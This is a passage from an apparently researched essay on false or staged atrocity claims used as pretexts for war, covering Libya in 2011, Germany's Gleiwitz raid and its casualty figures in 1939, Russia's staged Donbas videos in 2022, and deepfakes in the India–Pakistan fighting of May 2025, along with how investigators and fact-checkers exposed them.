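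Their argument is reasonable, but they made it four years later. Ajdabiya was also much smaller than Benghazi, where the uprising had begun. The air strikes stopped Gaddafi's advance, so nobody can know what his troops would have done in Benghazi. Investigators can later show that a reported event did not happen, but they cannot show that a predicted event would not have happened once somebody has acted to prevent it.

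### The mass rape claim

The story that Gaddafi's troops received Viagra so that they would rape women surfaced after foreign aircraft had destroyed tanks advancing on Benghazi. Rebels showed journalists packets they said came from the burned-out tanks. Rovera wondered why the packets were not charred.

On 28 April Susan Rice, the US ambassador to the United Nations, repeated the claim at a closed meeting of the Security Council. The next day American officials told reporters that US intelligence had no evidence for it. But on 8 June Luis Moreno-Ocampo, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, said there was evidence that the authorities had bought "Viagra-type" medicines for the troops. Cherif Bassiouni, who led the UN's human rights inquiry into Libya, suggested that this was part of a "massive hysteria", according to RNZ's *Libya rape claims questioned* (2011). He had heard the story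 in the rebel-held east, and government officials had made the same accusation against the rebels.

Supporters of the claim relied on statements from captured soldiers and a survey. StopVAW's *Libya* (2011) reported that loyalist prisoners and rape victims said Gaddafi had directly ordered the rapes. Amnesty interviewed two such prisoners alone and in separate rooms. They contradicted each other, and both said they had only heard about the rape they had earlier described taking part in. Like the Kuwaiti doctors who spoke in front of Iraqi officials, they had first talked to journalists while under the control of people with an interest in their answers.

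The Libyan psychologist Seham Sergewa said she had distributed 70,000 questionnaires and received more than 60,000 back, with 259 women reporting rape. A return rate of over 85 per cent would be remarkable in peacetime, let alone among people displaced by war. When Amnesty asked to meet some of the 140 victims she had interviewed, she said she had lost contact with them.

Amnesty and Human Rights Watch both said in June that they had found no evidence of mass rape. Rovera stressed that this did not rule it out, and the shame attached to rape in Libya gave victims a strong reason to stay silent. At least one account of rape was credible. On 26 March Eman al-Obeidy burst into a Tripoli hotel and told journalists that she had been gang-raped, before security men dragged her away.

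Human rights organisations differed over the allegations of rape in Libya. On 8 June, Amnesty International USA's *Gaddafi Uses Rape as a Weapon of War?* (2011) described rape as a weapon of war there without expressing doubt, although Amnesty's own investigators had not found a single victim. In 1990, Amnesty had also endorsed the incubator story before anyone from the organisation could visit Kuwait.

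The Viagra story came too late to cause the intervention and could only have helped to sustain a campaign that was lasting longer than ministers had predicted. Whatever the truth about the rapes, there was other evidence of abuses by the regime. Bassiouni's inquiry reported in June that government forces had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity, and Amnesty International's *The battle for Libya* (2011) covered killings, disappearances and torture, as well as abuses by the opposition.

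### Why the claims could have been decisive

In 1990 the Security Council authorised force because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and refused to leave. That authorisation did not depend on the incubator story, even if the story influenced some of the senators who voted in January 1991. Resolution 1973, by contrast, authorised force to protect civilians, so the air strikes would have had no legal basis without a serious threat to civilians.

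The Council's vote was also close. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained, including Russia and China, which could each have vetoed it. If two of the ten had abstained, the resolution would have failed. The House of Commons did not vote until 21 March, after the strikes had begun.

Some critics think protecting civilians was a pretext for removing Gaddafi. Pargeter described officials in London who saw the uprising as "our moment to get in and get rid of" him, though she and Joffé both acknowledged having no inside knowledge. The International Crisis Group observed in *Popular Protest in North Africa and the Middle East (V)* (2011) that by June the leading Western governments openly wanted regime change. According to MERIP's *Was the Libya Intervention Necessary* (2011), without foreign air strikes and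 intelligence, the rebels might not have been able to stop Gaddafi's flight from Sirte that October.

Evidence from later in the war does not reliably show what governments wanted in March, because aims can grow once fighting starts. But even if Britain and France wanted to remove Gaddafi from the start, they needed other members of the Security Council to believe that civilians were in danger. Exposing a false claim could therefore have influenced those members even if it did not change British or French aims.

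### The 2016 report and the case for acting early

The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, which included Clwyd during the inquiry, published its report on the Libya intervention on 14 September 2016. The committee concluded that the British government had "failed to identify that the threat to civilians was overstated" and had taken parts of Gaddafi's rhetoric at face value, as MaltaToday's *UK MPs place blame on Cameron's Libya intervention for country’s ‘collapse’* reported. It did not accuse ministers of inventing the threat. Its chairman, Crispin Blunt, accepted that British policy had begun with a desire to protect civilians, according to Wired-Gov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016).

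The government rejected the criticism, saying that Gaddafi "had the means and motivation to carry out his threats" and that the intervention had undoubtedly saved lives, according to Daily Monitor's *British government defends its role in Libya campaign*. H. A. Hellyer, a specialist on the region, wrote in The National's *The imperfect nature of the UK’s Libya report* (2016) that Libyans on both sides had taken the threat to Benghazi seriously, and that the Arab League had backed intervention for the same reason. He also noted that none of the witnesses who testified to the committee in person was Libyan. That is a serious gap in an inquiry that faulted the government for knowing too little about Libya. However, the fears of people in Benghazi are evidence of danger, not of what Gaddafi had ordered.

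These replies support a broader argument for acting before proof is complete. A government that waits for verified evidence of a massacre will usually get it after the victims are dead. The regime making the threat also controls where investigators can go, so if other governments demand strict proof, it benefits from keeping investigators out. The Libyan regime's record, including the 1996 massacre at Abu Salim prison and the shootings of February 2011, made its threat believable.

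The argument is strongest for steps that a government can reverse. Early in the crisis, International Crisis Group called for an arms embargo and an international commission to investigate the alleged crimes. These steps would have put pressure on Gaddafi while investigators checked the facts. Resolution 1970 did much the same. A government can't undo bombing if the reports turn out to be wrong, and in Libya the bombing contributed to the collapse of the state. Critics can also reply that Gaddafi's record supports both sides, since it includes Ajdabiya as well as Abu Salim.

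Debunking the claims earlier would probably have changed the wording of Resolution 1973 more than its outcome. The vote came just over three weeks after the first reports of air attacks, which was long enough to establish that those reports and the mercenary claim were doubtful. Without those claims, governments would still have known that Gaddafi's forces had shot protesters, that his aircraft were bombing rebel towns and that his troops were close to Benghazi. But two hesitant members might have abstained if they had also heard that the recapture of Ajdabiya had not led to a massacre.

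## Attacks staged by the invader: Poland in 1939 and Ukraine in 2022

Germany in 1939 and Russia in 2022 fabricated evidence themselves, or had local allies do it, and then invaded the country they were accusing. The governments that bombed Libya, by contrast, repeated claims that other people had made. The best-known German operation stayed secret for six years. Researchers exposed the first of the Russian videos within hours, but Russia still invaded.

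### German claims about Poland in the summer of 1939

By Polish statistics, 741,000 Germans lived in Poland. Their position worsened after March 1939, when Germany demanded territory from Poland. Polish authorities closed German organisations that they accused of spreading Nazi propaganda, and many Germans lost their jobs. German newspapers described this as mass persecution. French diplomats followed the coverage. One in Berlin reported on 1 August that people there expected the second half of the month to be critical, according to the dispatches in *The Polish Resistance and the German Press Campaign*.

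Sir Howard Kennard, the British ambassador in Warsaw, looked into some of the stories. German papers reported that Poles had beaten a prisoner named Karletan to death and thrown his wife and children out of a window. A *Manchester Guardian* correspondent visited Karletan in prison and found him in good health. The German press also put the number of refugees from Poland at 76,000. In *Messages from Kennard to Halifax on German Provocation*, Kennard (1939) thought 17,000 was "the absolute maximum". He added that a Polish journalist in Berlin had asked to see the refugee camps and apparently received no answer.

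Kennard admitted he could not check every allegation, and he relied a good deal on Polish officials. Even so, by 27 August he was telling London that the claims of mass ill-treatment were "gross exaggerations, if not complete falsifications". He supposed the Germans wanted to create a war spirit at home, impress opinion abroad and provoke Poland into a rash act. The British government published his confidential telegrams only after the war had begun.

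Hitler told the French ambassador that Poles had recently killed 24 Germans at Łódź and eight at Bielsko, but the Polish government denied both stories. *The Case of 58,000 "Volksdeutsche"* (Pospieszalski, 1959), a Polish study of the German claims, notes that a German consul also reported eight deaths near Bielsko. According to the consul, a lorry carrying 30 arrested Germans overturned and the Polish police opened fire. His report comes from a German propaganda collection, so the Bielsko deaths remain unverified.

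### Hitler's "propagandistic cause"

On 22 August 1939 Hitler told his commanders that he would "give a propagandistic cause for starting the war". It did not matter whether the cause was plausible, he said, because nobody would ask the victor whether he had told the truth. Prosecutors read notes of the speech to the International Military Tribunal (1945) at Nuremberg on 6 December. According to the notes, Hitler also said he had decided that spring that conflict with Poland had to come.

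A second piece of evidence is the diary of Gisbert von Romberg-Klitzing, a German landowner in western Poland who secretly worked for the German army, which Pospieszalski reprints. He wrote that the order to attack the next morning arrived on the afternoon of 25 August, and that another order postponed the attack at 11.20 that night. The army therefore had orders to invade six days before the staged raid at Gleiwitz, which was only a pretext.

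Another version of Hitler's speech is more explicit. In *The Obersalzberg Speech* (1939), he says he will have "a few companies in Polish uniform" attack in Upper Silesia or in the Protectorate, the occupied Czech lands. Historians have disputed this text, which ends with Hermann Göring dancing on a table. The German historian Norman Domeier argued in 2022 that it is genuine, according to Notes from Poland. He traces it to notes by Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, which reached the American journalist Louis Lochner. The text gives Saturday as the day of the attack. That Saturday was 26 August, which agrees with the landowner's diary.

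A British diplomat in Berlin sent this version to London on 25 August. If it is accurate, British officials had a description of the planned fakes almost a week before they happened and kept it to themselves. Publishing it would have been pre-emptive disclosure, the release of intelligence about a planned fabrication before it appears. But their only evidence would have been a typescript from a source they could not name, and Hitler would have denied it.

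### The raid on the Gleiwitz radio station

Most of what historians know about the staged attack at Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border, comes from Alfred Naujocks, an SS intelligence officer who helped carry it out. He swore an affidavit on 20 November 1945, and prosecutors read it at Nuremberg a month later. Naujocks said that Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the German security police, ordered him in about the second week of August 1939 to fake a Polish attack on the town's radio station. By his account, Heydrich told him that "actual proof" of Polish attacks was needed for the foreign press and for German propaganda.

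Naujocks travelled to Gleiwitz with a handful of men and waited for a fortnight. They were to hold the radio station long enough for a Polish-speaking German to broadcast a call for Poles to attack Germans. While waiting, he met Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, who was preparing a separate border incident. Müller said he had 12 or 13 condemned prisoners. A doctor would kill them by injection, then Müller's men would dress them in Polish uniforms, add gunshot wounds and show the bodies to reporters. Müller called the prisoners "canned goods" and had orders to supply one to Naujocks.

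Heydrich telephoned the code word at noon on 31 August. At eight that evening Naujocks and his men seized the station, broadcast for a few minutes and fired some shots. They left behind Franciszek Honiok, a farmer and seller of farm machinery whom the Gestapo had arrested the day before because he was known to sympathise with the Poles. The Gestapo had drugged him, and he died of gunshot wounds. At a customs post on the border, other SS men smashed windows and swore in broken Polish. According to HistoryNet, they left the bodies of six concentration camp inmates there, dressed in Polish uniform. The SS killed Honiok and the inmates to make the invented Polish attacks convincing.

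Naujocks was a prisoner when he wrote his account and had reasons to present himself as a man under orders, but other testimony supports it. Erwin von Lahousen, an officer in military intelligence, testified that his service had received an unexplained order to provide Polish uniforms for the SS. When the first army communiqué of the war mentioned Polish attacks, a colleague read it aloud and remarked that now they knew what the uniforms were for. Lahousen heard about the raid only from Canaris, so his evidence is stronger for the preparations than for the events at the station.

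### Who believed the German story

Hitler addressed the Reichstag on 1 September, when his army was already in Poland. In *Hitler's Declaration of War* (1939), he dwelt on the suffering of Germans in Danzig and the Polish Corridor. He mentioned border incidents from the previous night, calling three of them very serious, but did not name Gleiwitz. German officials took American correspondents to the scene, but no neutral investigator could examine it.

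On 26 August the British Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, warned that Hitler might use the supposed ill-treatment of Germans "at any moment as an excuse" for irrevocable action. In the telegrams collected in Kennard and Halifax (1939), *Messages between Kennard and Halifax on Potential War*, he tried to remove that excuse by suggesting neutral observers and an exchange of populations. On 30 August he asked Poland to order its officials not to shoot at members of the German minority who caused trouble, and to let those who wanted to leave go freely. The Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, had already accepted the exchange of populations in principle. These were sensible proposals for a real dispute over a minority, but they could not satisfy Hitler, who was using the dispute as an excuse.

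French diplomats had even more specific information. On 31 August, the day of the raid, their ambassador in Warsaw reported that a German under arrest in Katowice had confessed to a plan for fake attacks on German property in Poland. He said local Nazis had been preparing them for about ten days on the Gestapo's orders. A confession in Polish custody is not strong evidence by itself, but this one was close to the truth, and the French government later published it. Britain and France declared war on Germany on 3 September to honour their commitments to Poland, so the pretext had failed with the two foreign governments that mattered most. Full proof that the raid was staged came six years later.

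Many Germans may have believed the atrocity stories and still not wanted a war. The American correspondent William Shirer wrote in his Berlin diary on 31 August that everybody was against it. The stories may have had a worse effect on soldiers. The Institute of National Remembrance's *War crimes committed by the German Wehrmacht during the invasion of Poland* argues that the stories filled German troops with aggression that they took out on prisoners and civilians. The institute is a Polish state body, and the effect of a summer of newspaper stories is hard to separate from that of six years of Nazi indoctrination. But the argument is plausible, since German soldiers in 1914 had also killed Belgian civilians because of a false story.

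### From 5,437 dead to 58,000

After the invasion began, Poles did kill ethnic Germans. The worst killings took place in Bydgoszcz (Bromberg in German) on 3 September, as Polish troops retreated through the city. Polish prosecutors concluded in 1945 that German saboteurs had opened fire from about fifty places. German writers have blamed panic among the Polish troops, and historians still disagree. Pospieszalski believes the saboteurs existed but accepts that Polish soldiers sometimes imagined sabotage and killed innocent people.

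The German government first announced 5,437 murders, counted up to 17 November 1939. On 7 February 1940 an official at the Interior Ministry sent a coded telegram to eleven cities, telling them to use a new figure of 58,000 dead and missing, of whom 12,857 had been identified. The public announcement came three days later. It credited the research to an office in Poznań that was registering the graves of ethnic Germans, but the telegram suggests that the office got the figures from Berlin. Its director put a copy of the telegram in a secret file, together with two anonymous letters from people who called the number a lie. Newspapers abroad picked up the claim at once. *Polish Atrocities* (1940), in New Zealand's Waikato Times, reported it as a German allegation.

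Pospieszalski found the office's card index in Poznań in October 1945. He estimated from it that about 2,000 ethnic Germans had died in September 1939, including those who died in the fighting. The German occupiers had deported him and his family, and he was publishing in communist Poland, so he had reasons to prefer a low number. A West German book published in 1969 put the number at 3,841. The historians who wrote its introduction still agreed with him that the figure of 58,000 was a manipulation, if not an outright falsification.

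He also pointed out that 58,000 deaths would have amounted to half the adult German men in western Poland, and that the Polish army would have had to kill them in a few weeks while losing a war. By his account, German forces with complete control of Polish Pomerania needed more than three months to murder about 20,000 people there.

The inflated figure appeared five months after the invasion and helped justify the occupation. Roland Freisler, a senior official in the German Justice Ministry, cited the "mass crimes" of the Polish people as the basis for a special criminal law for Poles, under which a careless remark could lead to execution. In December 1941 Hitler moved the deaths to before the war, telling the Reichstag that more than 62,000 Germans had died in Poland in a few months of peace. His own Foreign Ministry had published a collection of documents on the persecution in 1939, and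 Pospieszalski counted 23 violent deaths in it, some of them doubtful.

Pospieszalski first challenged the 58,000 figure in an underground pamphlet in Warsaw in March 1943 and published his full evidence in 1959, nineteen years after the claim. Until then, West German historians still used a figure of about 15,000, which they got by counting the "identified" dead in the 1940 announcement but not the missing.

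### Russian claims about Donbas

Russian officials began accusing Ukraine of genocide in Donbas in 2014, when Russian-backed separatists started a war in that eastern region. Vladimir Putin said in December 2021 that events there looked like genocide, and on 15 February 2022, beside the German chancellor, he said they were genocide. In the following days Russian officials and media also claimed that there were mass graves of Russian speakers exterminated by Ukraine's army, a claim that BuzzFeed News' *Russia Is Spreading Garbage Information* called "utterly false".

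The United Nations human rights office counted at least 3,404 civilian deaths in Donbas between April 2014 and the end of 2021, on both sides of the front line, including the 298 people on the Malaysia Airlines plane shot down in July 2014. Both armies had shelled residential areas. More than 2,000 civilians on the ground died in the first year, and only 25 civilians died in 2021. The figures are evidence that the war had become much less deadly, and they do not support a claim that Ukraine was exterminating Russian speakers in 2022.

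On 3 February 2022 officials at the US State Department and the Pentagon tried to expose a fabrication before anyone had seen it. They said that Russia was planning a graphic video of a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses, actors playing mourners and destroyed buildings. They gave no evidence, and when an Associated Press reporter asked for some, the State Department's spokesman replied that his statement was itself the declassified information. The reporter reminded him of US intelligence claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

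Separatist authorities and Russian media released a series of dubious reports two weeks later. Real fighting along the front line had also increased at the time, which made the staged scenes more believable. On 17 February, for example, a shell hit a kindergarten on the Ukrainian side and injured three adults.

| Published | Claim | First public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February | Ukraine is about to attack, so separatist leaders order an evacuation | 18 February |
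| 18 February | Polish-speaking saboteurs try to blow up a tank of chlorine | By 20 February |
| 18 February | A car bomb targets the head of a separatist militia | 19 February |
| 20 February | Ukrainian shelling tears off a civilian's leg | 21 February |
| 21 February | Ukrainian forces shell a Russian border post and cross the border | 21 February |
| 22 February | Two roadside bombs kill three civilians | 23 February |

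### How investigators checked the videos

Bellingcat specialises in open-source investigation, which means checking claims against material that anyone can obtain, such as satellite images or the videos themselves. The group had years of practice checking Russian claims. In *Why Bellingcat hopes focus on accountability can help mitigate horrors of war* (2022), its researcher Nick Waters recalls that Russia's defence ministry had published faked satellite images to blame Ukraine for shooting down the Malaysian plane, and writes that investigators were ready by 2022.

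Investigators started with the metadata, the information that a camera or editing program stores inside a file. They download the file from the channel that first published it and compare its creation date with the story. The leaders of the two separatist regions, Donetsk and Luhansk, published their evacuation messages on 18 February, but both files dated from 16 February, before the fighting had increased much. In his message, the Donetsk leader, Denis Pushilin, said that it was 18 February.

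Anyone can change or delete metadata, so a date that fits the story proves little, but a date that contradicts it is better evidence because a forger would have no reason to add it. A camera set to the wrong date could produce the same discrepancy, but two leaders in different cities are unlikely to have had cameras that were off by the same two days. Pushilin's remark also suggests that somebody had chosen the publication date in advance.

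A separatist militia said it had recovered the chlorine video from a dead saboteur. The video's creation date was 8 February, ten days before the supposed attack, and the metadata showed that it had been in a folder created on 4 February. Euromaidan Press' *The busted info ops driving Russia's false flag pretexts for invading Ukraine* (2022) also noted that a Russian state news agency attributed the video to a saboteur's camera, while a reporter said the militia had filmed it. Investigators matched the sound of explosions to a YouTube video of a Finnish military exercise. The wrong date could conceivably have been a mistake, but someone must have added the explosions deliberately.

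Investigators next check where the footage was filmed. They look for fixed features, such as a bend in a track, a line of trees or a pylon, and search satellite images for the same arrangement. On 21 February this method showed that footage of the shelled border post and of the alleged Ukrainian incursion was filmed at the same spot. The place where the Ukrainian vehicles had supposedly entered Russia was well inside separatist territory, where Ukrainian forces could hardly have driven unnoticed. The armoured vehicle was also a type that Ukraine's army reportedly did not use.

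Other mistakes were visible on close inspection. The man who had supposedly just lost his leg already had the fitting for an artificial one. The militia leader's bombed car, an old jeep, seemed to carry the number plates of a much newer vehicle photographed months before. Nobody independently confirmed that the plates matched, so the evidence that the car bombing was staged is weaker than the evidence for the other incidents.

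Assessing the evidence from the roadside bombing required medical knowledge. In an autopsy, a pathologist saws off the top of the skull to reach the brain, leaving a straight, clean edge, whereas an explosion breaks bone irregularly. Images from the scene on 22 February showed a body with a skull cut like those in autopsies. If it was an autopsy cut, the person had died and passed through a mortuary before the bomb went off. The two vehicles also had no number plates and seemed to be standing still when the bombs exploded, though neither detail would prove much on its own.

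The American news site Grid reported the autopsy cuts on 23 February, the day before the invasion. Bellingcat consulted experts for a fuller account, *'Exploiting Cadavers' and 'Faked IEDs'*, published after the invasion began. The scene appears to have used cadavers, but the experts could not confirm this because they had only images to examine. Nobody has publicly established who the dead were or how they died. The organisers may have taken the bodies from a mortuary, whereas the SS had murdered people for the same purpose.

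### What exposure changed in 2022

By 23 February, the day before Russian forces invaded, people outside Russia could easily find a refutation of almost every staged scene. That day Bellingcat published its first collection, *Documenting and Debunking Dubious Footage from Ukraine's Frontlines* (Dreger, 2022), which found little solid evidence for many of the claims.

Earlier exposure would almost certainly not have stopped them. Russia had more than 150,000 troops near Ukraine's borders before the first video came out, and President Joe Biden said on 18 February that he was convinced Putin had decided to invade. Russian television presented a meeting of Putin's Security Council on 21 February as an emergency session in the late afternoon, but the participants' watches showed about noon. The date of Putin's decision is still unknown, but these preparations would make little sense if he had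 been waiting to see how the videos were received.

Putin's speech announcing the invasion relied on a general charge, that people in Donbas had faced genocide for eight years. He named none of the staged incidents, just as Hitler had not named Gleiwitz. A leader who makes a general charge loses little when investigators disprove one incident. To answer the charge itself, investigators need casualty records covering several years, which are less engaging than a video and take longer to explain.

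The audience may not have heard the refutations either. Sergiy Kvit, a former Ukrainian education minister, thought that most of the fakes were meant for Russian speakers. The Moscow Times' *Information War Rages Ahead of Feared Russian Invasion* (2022) quotes him as saying "it looks like they are preparing an invasion". He was on one side of the conflict, but the crudeness of the videos supports his view, since their makers had little hope of fooling foreign investigators. In March 2022 the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that 81 per cent of Russians supported their army's actions. Russia had just made it a crime to spread "false information" about the army, so some people probably hid their doubts. As in Belgrade in 1991, a quick refutation had little chance of reaching people who depended on state television.

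### The genocide claim before the International Court of Justice

Two days after the invasion, Ukraine filed a case at the International Court of Justice, arguing that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide and was using the accusation to justify a war. Russia did not attend the hearing but wrote to the court that it had acted in self-defence and that the Genocide Convention was not its legal basis for using force.

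On 16 March the court said it was "not in possession of evidence substantiating" Russia's allegation. It also doubted that the Convention allows one country to use force unilaterally in another to prevent or punish an alleged genocide. The court voted 13 to 2, with the Russian and Chinese judges against, to order Russia to suspend its military operations immediately, but Russia ignored the order.

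The March 2022 order was an early ruling on urgent measures, and the judges did not decide whether genocide had occurred. In February 2024 the court agreed to rule on whether there was credible evidence that Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, but it declined to decide whether Russia's invasion had broken the Genocide Convention. The 2022 order is still relevant to the general charge of genocide because Russia had made that charge for more than seven years and then did not use the hearing to present its evidence.

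### Whether the American disclosure helped

Supporters of pre-emptive disclosure accept that it did not prevent the war, but argue that it deprived Russia of a believable excuse and helped allies act together. Germany suspended the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline on 22 February, after Putin recognised the separatist regions as states. On 2 March, 141 countries in the UN General Assembly voted to demand that Russia withdraw, and five voted against.

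The invasion itself explains much of this unity. In 1939 Britain and France recognized the German claims as false without having published any intelligence beforehand, and they went to war within three days. In 2022 the American warnings did not convince all the allies who heard them. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said in March that the Americans had been right about an attack, while French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would be too damaging to Russia. The memory of Iraq also weakened American credibility. The disclosures probably helped more after the invasion proved them right, by making it hard for any allied government to treat Russia's claims as possibly true.

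There is better evidence that disclosure prepared journalists and researchers. On 17 February the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, told the Security Council that Russia might invent a terrorist bombing, a mass grave or a chemical attack. A car bomb, accusations about mass graves and the chlorine video followed almost at once. Reporters who had heard Blinken had a reason to check the files before repeating the claims. But Bellingcat already had the skills and motive to check them, and would probably have done so anyway.

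The video described in the disclosure of 3 February, with corpses and actors playing mourners, did not appear in that form, but nobody can say whether the disclosure stopped it. Russia may have dropped the plan because of the publicity, the intelligence may have been wrong, or the roadside bomb scene may have been a smaller version of the planned video. The publicity clearly did not stop the fabrication of evidence, because the folder for the chlorine video dates from the day after the American announcement.

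A government can also fake a warning. In December 2021 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that American mercenaries had brought chemicals to eastern Ukraine to stage a provocation, and the chlorine video later seemed to confirm it. Russia made a similar accusation in October 2022, about a Ukrainian "dirty bomb". Officials who announce that an enemy is about to fake an atrocity may be preparing the public to recognise the enemy's lie, to believe the officials' own lie or to dismiss a real crime. Neither the Americans nor Shoigu gave evidence with their warnings. Outsiders could judge between the two only after the videos appeared, and could do so then because the makers had been careless with the files.

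## Fake footage in the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 followed a real massacre, and most of the known fakes appeared after the first missiles were fired. In Ukraine, by contrast, Russia's local allies staged attacks before the invasion.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The deaths are not in doubt, but responsibility is disputed. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and asked for a neutral investigation. According to Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking organisation, a group called The Resistance Front claimed the attack and later withdrew the claim.

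Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir in what it called Operation Sindoor. It said the targets were terrorist infrastructure. Pakistani authorities reported at least 31 dead, and Soch independently confirmed several civilian deaths, including two children. The same day, Pakistani shelling killed twelve civilians in Poonch, on the Indian side. The two countries then attacked each other with drones and missiles until a ceasefire on 10 May.

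A few fakes appeared before India's strikes. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) describes a false report on 30 April of an attack on the Pakistani city of Sialkot. On 1 May somebody posted a deepfake of President Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" if it attacked India. Neither is likely to have misled the Indian government, which knew whether its own forces had attacked Sialkot and could ask Washington what Trump had said.

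### Old wars, video games and invented victories

Much of the false material did not involve AI. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a think tank in Washington, found that the most common fakes in both countries were recycled pictures and video, including footage from Gaza, Ukraine, Turkey and Indonesia (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025, *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*). On 7 May the Hindi news channel Aaj Tak presented footage of Israeli air strikes on Gaza in 2023 as Indian strikes on the Pakistani city of Bahawalpur. Two days later it presented a 2021 video of Israel's air defences as a Pakistani attack being stopped over Rajasthan, according to Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars*. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, traced footage of another supposed Indian strike, viewed 5.1 million times, to Iranian missiles hitting an Israeli air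 base in October 2024.

Users on both sides also passed off clips from military video games as combat footage. A flight simulator clip of Pakistani jets being shot down over the Indian town of Bhuj drew 2.2 million views. On 8 May a Pakistani government account posted a montage that included a clip from the game *Arma III*.

Indian television channels falsely reported that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest after a coup and that Indian forces had taken Islamabad. The story that India's navy had destroyed the port of Karachi shows how such reports grew. At about 11 p.m. Indian time on 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account on X wrote that the whole port was "in ashes". *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that at least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on the port based on claims like this one. Kiren Rijiju, a minister in the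 Indian government, shared a news post that illustrated the attack with a picture of a 2023 naval drill. On 9 May the port's own account, where a cautious editor would have looked for a denial, announced "heavy damage" from an Indian strike. The port later said the account had been hacked.

Khan (2025), in *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, describes a loop in which a journalist finds a claim on social media, a channel broadcasts it, and users post the broadcast as confirmation. British newspapers and their readers spread the corpse factory rumour in much the same way, but over months rather than hours.

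Some people spread false claims knowingly. The Jaipur Dialogues, a nationalist account with more than 460,000 followers, told readers, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." An unnamed Indian security official told *The Washington Post* that misinformation had been a deliberate tactic and had backfired, according to Global Voices. Pakistani outlets also invented victories, and Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025) includes the state news agency among them. The most persistent Pakistani story was the false claim that Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot, Squadron Leader Shivangi Singh, which social media users supported with AI-generated pictures and video.

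### The deepfake of Pakistan's military spokesman

On 8 May a fake video appeared of Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, admitting that Pakistan had lost two JF-17 fighter jets. In the video he called the loss an emotional blow and urged Pakistan's counterparts to choose dialogue. The makers took footage from a real press conference, replaced his voice with an AI-generated one and altered his lips to match.

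The video quickly passed from X into the news. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* names four Indian outlets that treated it as genuine:

- *News18 Bangla* broadcast part of the clip and later took its video down.
- *The Times of India* published "Pakistan admits India shot down 2 of its JK-17 jets", then rewrote the headline and the story. The web address still contained the old headline.
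- *The Statesman* and the *Free Press Journal* published similar articles and later removed them.

Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, worked from archived copies of the deleted articles. It does not say when they were deleted or mention any published corrections. Deleting an article stops new readers from finding it but does not alert people who already read it that it was wrong.

Refutations came quickly. On 8 May an open-source investigation account on X warned that the video was altered, and the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune quoted the warning in *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. The newspaper thought the footage came from the 8 May briefing. Indian fact-checkers more convincingly traced it to a press conference on 27 December 2024, where the same journalists wore the same clothes and sat in the same seats. At 1.15 p.m. Indian time on 9 May, the fact-checking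 site BOOM published Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, had confirmed to BOOM that the voice was synthetic and did not match the mouth.

Debunking the video therefore took about a day at most, similar to the time Reuters took to withdraw its Vukovar story in 1991. By 14 May the two most popular posts of the video that ISD found had 824,800 and 365,000 views, and neither carried a correction. Sagar and Mahajan (2025), in *The Digital Frontier*, say that users shared the video nearly 700,000 times before Bellingcat exposed it, but that number probably refers to views, since it is close to the view counts. X blocked thousands of Pakistani accounts in India during the conflict, which made it harder for Indians to see a Pakistani denial.

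Nighat Dad, founder of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, told the broadcaster ABC that the lip movements were "nearly perfect" and that only the dialect and some mispronounced Urdu showed that the clip was fake, according to RNZ (2025). Farid and Alt News did notice problems with the lips, but they were examining the clip closely, while most viewers were watching it on a phone. The fact-checkers could also look for the original footage. A wholly generated picture has no original, but people can sometimes check it against the place it shows. An AI-generated image of Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in ruins reached 9.6 million views while the stadium was still standing.

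Chaudhry's admission was fake, but exposing it did not settle whether Pakistan had lost any jets. In August 2025 India's air chief, A.P. Singh, said that India had shot down at least five Pakistani fighters. The Week's *Did India lose 6 jets and a Heron UAV during Operation Sindoor?* (2025) reports that a deepfake of Singh admitting Indian losses followed. India had not confirmed losing jets of its own until weeks after the ceasefire. While both governments were withholding or disputing losses, a forged confession offered an answer that audiences badly wanted.

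### How many false posts carried a warning

The most widely quoted figure comes from CSOH. Its researchers used keywords and hashtags from false stories that fact-checkers had already identified to collect 1,200 posts from several platforms. Of the 437 posts on X that they examined, 179 came from verified accounts, a status that users can buy, and 73 (17 per cent) carried a Community Note, a correction that X users write and attach to a post.

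Press accounts give different totals. A *Guardian* article, which CSOH republished as *Disinformation spread to mainstream channels in what experts call deliberate ‘informational warfare’*, refers to 427 posts on X, of which 73 carried a warning. The report gives 437 more than once, and a co-author repeated that number in June, so 427 is probably a slip. The share of posts with a warning is 17 per cent either way. The figure of 1,200 covers material collected from all platforms, so it is the wrong total for calculating that share.

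The researchers started from stories that fact-checkers had already exposed rather than drawing a random sample, so the 17 per cent is not an estimate for all false posts about the conflict. Users writing notes could have cited those fact-checks, so posts that nobody had checked may have carried notes even less often.

ISD's researchers used news reports, official statements and existing notes to identify false claims circulating on X between 6 and 11 May, then searched for the posts with the most engagement. They did not calculate a share, but they recorded when notes appeared on particular posts. The table combines their examples with the stadium image from the CSOH report.

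| Post on X | What it was | Views | Community Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawalpindi stadium in ruins | AI-generated image | 9.6 million | None |
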